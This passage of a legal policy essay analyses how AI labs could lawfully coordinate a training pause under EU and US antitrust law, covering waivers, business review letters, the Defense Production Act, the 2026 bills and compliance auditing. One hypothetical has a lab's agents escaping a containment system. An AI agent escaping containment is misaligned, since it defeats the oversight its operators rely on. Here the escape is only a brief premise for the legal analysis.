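Most of the likely members of a pause are American, but Article 101 covers foreign companies that carry out an agreement in Europe or foreseeably affect competition there. A, B and C sell models to European customers, who would also go without any model the companies agreed not to train. The companies therefore could not avoid Article 101 by leaving Europe out of the agreement.

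With an antitrust waiver, the US government could promise not to enforce American law against the companies, and Congress could also stop private lawsuits under that law, but neither could change the EU treaty. The Court of Justice considered a similar situation in *Wood Pulp* (1988), where some of the wood pulp producers belonged to an American export association that US law exempted from antitrust rules. They argued that Europe should not punish what American law allowed. The Court replied that the American statute permitted export cartels but did not require them, so the producers could obey both legal systems by not forming one. It annulled the finding against the association for a different reason.

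A waiver for an AI pause would normally be a permission of the same kind. If Congress ordered the companies to stop, they would have a much better defence, because they could argue that they had no choice and had not agreed to anything. However, the Court has not decided exactly how far a foreign order would excuse them.

A lawyer would want this risk settled in advance, because the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover and customers can sue for their losses in national courts. The EU and the United States agreed in 1991 to take account of each other's important interests in competition cases, so the US government could ask the Commission to hold back, but the Commission would not have to agree.

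A, B and C could instead ask the Commission for informal guidance. It has recently begun to answer "novel and unresolved" questions under a notice it revised in 2022, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*. One of its first two guidance letters concerned an agreement to cut carbon emissions in European ports by helping them move to battery-electric container-handling equipment. An AI pause would be novel, but a letter would not bind the courts, and the companies would have to describe the terms of the pause precisely. The public statements of 2026 are still far too vague to supply those terms.

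Under the 2023 guidelines, companies can agree to comply with sufficiently precise requirements or prohibitions in a binding international treaty, even if a country that signed it has failed to enforce them. This rule is in the chapter on sustainability, so it may not apply to AI. But if the EU joined a treaty that banned training runs above a stated size, an agreement among A, B and C to respect that limit would be much safer than one based on a waiver from Washington.

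## Legal permission for a pause: the waiver request and its alternatives

In his September essay, Amodei asked for an American waiver, which would not bind the Commission. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" as ways to support coordination that would otherwise be legally difficult. This coordination could include limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Miller (2026), an antitrust lawyer, describes the request as a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

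In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic asked regulators only to explain which kinds of safety coordination existing law already allowed. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October 2026 AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

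No official has a general power to suspend the Sherman Act, so the word "waiver" can mislead. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, so the companies would normally need a statute for full protection.

### The objections to a waiver

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with one another. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.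 David Sacks later made a similar charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan as a whole.

This objection is more convincing against some pauses than others. A licensing system with expensive tests could well protect A, B and C from newcomers. But if the three only promised one another to stop runs above 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a smaller company would be free to catch up. The pause would then protect their lead only if newcomers had to obey the same limit or could not afford to reach it.

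Other critics think the companies already have enough room to cooperate. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. He also said companies can make safe products without coordinating. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous or untested products. Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the Antitrust Division in September, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said the department was considering guidance.

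Even OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver to talk with competitors about safety. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks the companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Of the seven experts whose answers it published, six opposed an exemption or saw no need for one, and five favoured guidance. One said industries had a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought Congress would write a poor exemption but wished for more confidence in the current agencies. A third wanted government regulation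 instead, arguing that the developers had shown they would not make AI safe by themselves.

Lehane and Kanter are probably right about most safety work, but they could still be wrong about a pause. Kanter's claim that companies need not coordinate also assumes that each can be careful alone without losing out to its rivals, and the prisoner's dilemma is a reason to doubt that.

### From a safety conversation to an agreement to stop

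Suppose lab A discovers that its agents can escape from a widely used containment system. On Monday it tells labs B and C how the agents escaped and how to fix the fault. This is ordinary security cooperation and carries little antitrust risk. On Tuesday the three labs discuss how large a training run they could safely attempt. They have not agreed to anything yet, but they are discussing one another's plans. On Wednesday they promise not to exceed 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is an agreement that restricts their output.

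A waiver for "safety conversations" would clearly cover Monday and might cover Tuesday, but it would not necessarily cover Wednesday. If each company instead announced a limit separately after the talks, a plaintiff could argue that the matching announcements showed an agreement. The waiver would therefore need to specify whether a court could use the protected conversations as evidence, and whether the companies could act on what they had discussed.

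Uncertainty about antitrust law has already limited cooperation less controversial than a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released to the public. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. Just Security argues that antitrust fears also prevented a joint response to adversarial distillation, in which someone queries a model many times to copy its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others share some safety information, does not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups. Guidance could help with these problems even if it didn't cover a pause.

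### Business review letters

A business review letter is the quickest formal answer the companies could get. A, B and C would describe their plan to the Justice Department, which would state whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. The department considers only proposed conduct, so the companies would have to apply before they began the pause. They would also have to disclose all the relevant facts, because a letter based on an incomplete description offers little protection.

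The letter covers only the plan described in it. Companies cleared for a six-month pause would need to ask again to extend it to nine months. The department can also change its position later, though according to its rules it has never brought a criminal case over a plan it had cleared on full and true disclosure. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Neither the department's letter nor an FTC opinion binds private plaintiffs, states or judges.

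Just Security warns that both procedures often take months, which is too slow in an emergency. But the agencies can choose to move faster. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer urgent public-health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Justice Department then cleared a plan by medical-supply distributors to work with the government to get protective equipment to hospitals. That plan was much easier to approve than a pause would be, because the distributors wanted to increase supply.

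The department publishes these requests and its replies, so if it refused to approve the pause, anyone who later sued over a similar agreement could read its reasons. The companies could reduce this risk by first asking about a narrower plan, such as joint testing or a shared auditor, and leaving each company to decide for itself when to stop training.

The answer could also depend on who is in office. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Antitrust Division, according to The Legal 500, so companies cannot assume that Woodward's openness will remain the division's policy.

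### New guidelines on cooperation

The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He may therefore support new guidance despite his suspicion of exemptions.

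The old guidelines contained "safety zones", kinds of cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts outside the group had the ability and incentive to compete with it. Neither zone protected an agreement that was illegal per se.

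These rules would be of little use for a pause among the leading companies, even if the agencies restored them unchanged. A, B and C would probably exceed the 20% limit. They might qualify for the research zone if three equally capable rivals stayed outside the agreement, but the pause would then be less useful because those rivals could keep training.

The agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines between 23 February and 24 April 2026. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC now at the Mercatus Center, responded with *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He proposed safe harbours for AI research, infrastructure, safety testing and some exchanges of information, but excluded bare agreements on output. His proposal would therefore help A, B and C design a test together but not agree to stop training.

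In July the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By early December they do not appear to have published a replacement or any guidance on an AI pause. The Justice Department issued new AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme. The guidance mainly covers continuing monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do without approval.

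Guidelines, like a letter, leave private plaintiffs and states free to sue. The Mondaq analysis notes that judges may find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but an agency cannot create a new statutory exemption. It could tell A, B and C that it would not challenge an agreement, but that would not make the agreement lawful.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection, and the companies do not have to ask for permission. If their project qualifies, a court must apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, even if the plaintiff sues under a similar state law.

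The companies can also limit what they would owe if they lost a lawsuit by notifying the two agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement. A successful plaintiff could then recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. In the invented example from the subscribers' lawsuit, the companies would owe $150 million instead of $450 million. The notice must identify the members and describe the project's aims, and the government publishes a summary of it.

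Joint work on detecting escaping agents could fit comfortably within the Act, which covers theoretical research, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Congress later extended similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards, but that protection does not automatically cover the companies taking part.

The Act's exclusions leave most pauses unprotected. It does not protect agreements restricting what the members sell outside the project. It also excludes most restrictions on their other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the project's confidential information. A promise by A, B and C to stop training their own models would restrict both their research and their future products. Adding that promise to a properly notified research project would not protect it under the Act, although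 a court could still find it lawful under the ordinary rules.

Felstead would amend the Act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Congress could limit this permission to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. That limit would suit a pause that followed a failed test better than it would suit a general promise to train more slowly.

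But an amendment that only guaranteed the rule of reason would not solve the companies' problem, because under *Professional Engineers* a court applying that rule considers only effects on competition. Congress would therefore have to declare the pause lawful or require courts to consider the reduction in risk.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

A less familiar route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president, or an official acting for him, to invite companies to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. A company that proves it followed an approved agreement and the Act's procedures has a defence against federal antitrust claims and similar state claims, including those from private plaintiffs. It loses the defence if its purpose was to violate antitrust law.

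The procedure involves much more supervision than a business review letter. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find in writing that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Federal officials attend the meetings, and someone must keep a full record. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies during the pandemic.

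A, B and C could argue that a pause fits the Act because the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Amodei warned in September that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. If the government found that danger credible, it could propose an agreement to stop training the models that posed it until the companies had better controls.

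The opposing argument is that Congress passed the Act mainly to make sure the country could produce what it needed, while a pause would use it to reduce production. Section 708 does not seem to require greater output, so a pause might qualify, but no court has decided the question. A plaintiff could also argue that a general slowdown is too loosely connected to a particular threat to infrastructure.

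The political difficulty is probably greater, because the companies cannot start the procedure themselves and President Trump opposes a slowdown. But if a serious incident changed his mind, this route could be faster than persuading Congress to pass a new exemption.

### The exemption bills of 2026

Congress was already considering narrower exemptions before Amodei published his essay. In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) described it as a safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures against defined national security risks. It would keep the existing bans on price-fixing, monopolisation and other anticompetitive conduct.

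The U.S. Senate text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers threats such as copying a model's weights, distilling its abilities and planting malicious code. It would let A warn B that someone was trying to steal its model. B would more naturally respond by improving its security than by halting training for six months.

Representative Bob Latta, who leads the House version of the bill with George Whitesides (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that came closer to covering a pause. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* first covers safety information more generally. It also includes a separate exemption for exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies that reduce AI security risks through delay.

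Latta's wording covers more than safety conversations, but it may not cover an agreement to delay. It protects providing or exchanging "information or assistance" to coordinate a strategy. A, B and C would argue that this must include carrying out the strategy, since permission to plan an illegal delay would be pointless. A plaintiff would reply that Congress had exempted the planning but not the delay itself. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so Congress would be wise to explicitly exempt the agreement to delay.

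The amendment also requires an "exclusive purpose". A company that wanted to reduce risk but also welcomed postponing $700 million of spending might have trouble proving that safety was its only purpose. A requirement that the pause reasonably address a specified danger would be easier for a court to apply, because it would depend less on executives' motives.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill. Lawmakers were still working on the year-end defence bill in early December, so companies could not yet rely on the exemption.

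After the MIT case, Congress gave colleges an antitrust exemption to agree on common ways of assessing financial need, provided they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. In 2022 former students sued 17 universities, alleging that some had favoured wealthy applicants and therefore did not qualify. Most of the universities later settled, for about $320 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing. An AI exemption with vague conditions could leave A, B and C in a similar dispute over whether they qualified, after they had already paused.

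Congress would also have to address state law, because an exemption from federal antitrust law alone might leave the companies exposed under California's antitrust law. The statute should specify whether it overrides state claims and whether it protects the auditor as well as the developers. Otherwise, a plaintiff could challenge the verification system even if the pause itself was exempt.

### Laws that would impose a pause

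A law that required A, B and C to stop would avoid much of this, because it would replace their agreement. They should still avoid adding terms of their own. If the law stopped them for 60 days and they agreed to wait for 90, the last 30 days would be their own restriction.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The power over internal use is valuable because the secretary could use it to stop a dangerous model before it reached customers.

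However, an order against A would not necessarily stop B and C. The secretary might need to show that each of their models also presented an imminent risk. Such orders could work when several models had the same known fault, but they would be poorly suited to a pause meant to give researchers time before any danger became imminent.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt some advanced AI development while the government built a new regulator. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the temporary restrictions would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about three days. Tom's Guide reports in *A new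 bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was still in committee.

Democrats will have more seats in the new Congress, but not enough to impose a pause alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that some Republicans may support new safeguards, but that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

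A state could instead try to authorise a pause under state-action immunity, one of the two narrow doctrines that might have protected the California car agreement. The state would need to adopt a clear policy authorising the pause and actively supervise it, and the immunity would apply against private plaintiffs too. California could in principle create such a scheme, but merely praising a pause would not be enough. A state law that slowed AI development nationwide would also face a serious constitutional challenge.

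These routes offer very different kinds of protection:

| Route | Who can grant it | What it covers | Effect on private and state lawsuits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The plan described in the request | Does not stop them | Yes, but only as a statement that the department does not intend to sue |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | General kinds of cooperation | Do not stop them, though judges may find them persuasive | Possibly as enforcement policy, but current proposals exclude bare output limits |
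| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Already law; companies notify the agencies to limit damages | Qualifying joint research and production | Guarantees the rule of reason; notice limits damages | Generally not, because of the exclusions |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President or a delegated official, with the attorney general's finding | An approved agreement to help national defence | Provides a defence against both | Perhaps, but untested |
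| New exemption | Congress | Whatever the statute specifies | Can block both if written to do so | Yes, if it covers the stop as well as the talks |
| Compulsory pause | Congress | Whatever the statute orders | Gives companies a strong defence for obeying it | Yes |
| State-supervised pause | State legislature and supervising officials | Conduct under a clear state policy | Can block federal antitrust claims; the state must settle its own law | Possibly, subject to constitutional limits |

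### What verification could reveal to rivals

Permission to stop training would not automatically allow A, B and C to show one another their records. Exchanging information can violate Section 1 even if the companies never agree on prices or output. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned an exchange of price information among makers of cardboard boxes because it had helped to stabilise prices. Courts now usually apply the rule of reason to such exchanges, considering how concentrated the market is and whether the information is recent, specific and unavailable to the public.

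Information about a pause could easily be all three. Suppose A tells B that it stopped the example run at 60% complete. The whole run takes 145 days on A's 100,000 H100s, so B can calculate that A needs another 58 days of training. B then knows roughly when a better model could arrive. B might delay its own release, or avoid cutting prices, because it knows A cannot offer a better model soon.

The chip data that would help B verify A's compliance with the pause would also help B compete less vigorously after the pause ended. If B learns that A has spare capacity, it can estimate how many customers A could serve and how cheaply. A list of A's planned maintenance could show B when A would be short of chips.

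The older rules on information exchange are poorly suited to verification. One member of the Chamber's July panel wanted the agencies to restore a safe harbour from their 1996 statements on health care. The safe harbour let a third party collect price and cost data if the data was more than three months old, came from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of any statistic, and was combined so that nobody could identify a participant. An auditor checking A, B and C needs recent information about three identified companies, so it could not meet those conditions when reporting to the companies.

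Combining the figures would not hide much either. If the auditor reported a total of 240,000 active chips for the three companies, A could subtract its own 100,000 and learn that B and C had 140,000 together. If only two companies were in the pause, each could calculate the other's exact figure from the total.

### What the 2014 cybersecurity statement allows

The Justice Department and the FTC addressed a related problem in a 2014 statement, which said that companies could usually share technical information about cybersecurity threats without raising antitrust concerns. Examples include the digital signature of a malicious program and a description of how to block an attack. Such information helps companies protect their systems but usually reveals little about their prices or future products.

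The statement distinguished this from sharing prices, output, costs, customer information or business plans. Applied to AI, it would support A telling B which software flaw A's agents had used, what behaviour had preceded the escape and which defence had worked. A should leave out the size of its next training run and the expected release date. If the model's size mattered to the danger, A could give a broad range instead of the exact figure.

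The statement described how the agencies would use their discretion but did not change the law. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts certain exchanges of threat information and defensive measures from antitrust law. But the Act does not permit exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", and a training schedule looks very much like future competitive planning. The Act also lapsed for several weeks in 2025 before Congress renewed it, so A, B and C would have to check that it was still in force.

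Felstead thinks there is some merit in reading the 2015 Act to cover relevant AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so expressly. Even a broader version of the Act's antitrust exemption would mainly let labs warn one another about danger. It would not authorise a lab to send its rivals the daily chip records needed to prove that it had paused training.

### Reporting only whether each company complied

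A, B and C could give those records (their chip counts, job logs and training dates) to an independent body that would keep them from competitors. The body would check them against a rule written in advance and report each company as "compliant" or "not compliant". This would use the single-auditor design from the 2023 scheme, with stricter limits on what the auditor could pass on.

If A had promised not to run anything above 2 × 10^26 FLOP, B would learn from a report of compliance only that A had kept that promise. B would not learn whether A was far below the limit, which chips it was using or how much training remained. B would also learn less from a report on fixed monthly dates than from an alert every time A's activity changed.

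The auditor would also need internal safeguards. Abbott recommends independent administrators, access controls and "clean rooms", restricted settings where approved people can examine sensitive data. The agreement could bar the auditor's staff from advising a rival on products or pricing, and require them to wait before taking a job at one. The companies could prevent their executives from asking informal questions about another member by sending every enquiry through a lawyer or government official.

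Doubtful evidence would be harder to handle. Suppose the auditor cannot explain 8 million chip-hours in C's records. Calling C compliant would hide the doubt from A and B, but calling it non-compliant might end the pause over a bookkeeping error. The body could instead give C a short, fixed period to explain the gap, and send the evidence to an arbitrator if C could not. Allowing a third result, "unable to confirm", would be more honest than calling every case compliant or non-compliant. It would reveal slightly more about C than those two results would, but probably still much less than the underlying records.

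If the arbitrator found a breach, A and B would need to know whether C had stopped and whether it had gained enough to matter, but they would not need to see its code, customer list or full training schedule. The body could report the size of the breach in broad bands, perhaps up to 10% above the limit and over 10%, and let the other companies decide whether to resume.

Limiting the reports would reduce the risk from exchanging sensitive information, but it would not make an unlawful pause lawful. In an ordinary cartel, an independent monitor that reliably reported who had kept to the output limit would make the cartel more effective. A, B and C would still need permission for their agreement to pause training, or a good argument that they did not need it.

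The companies could, however, start with a verification system without such a promise. A could decide on its own to pause and ask the independent body to confirm that the pause started and finished on the announced dates. B and C could decide separately, without promising to follow A. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter covering the body, its data protections and the wording of its reports. A favourable letter would not rule out private lawsuits, but the companies would have tested the method before they needed it for a coordinated pause.
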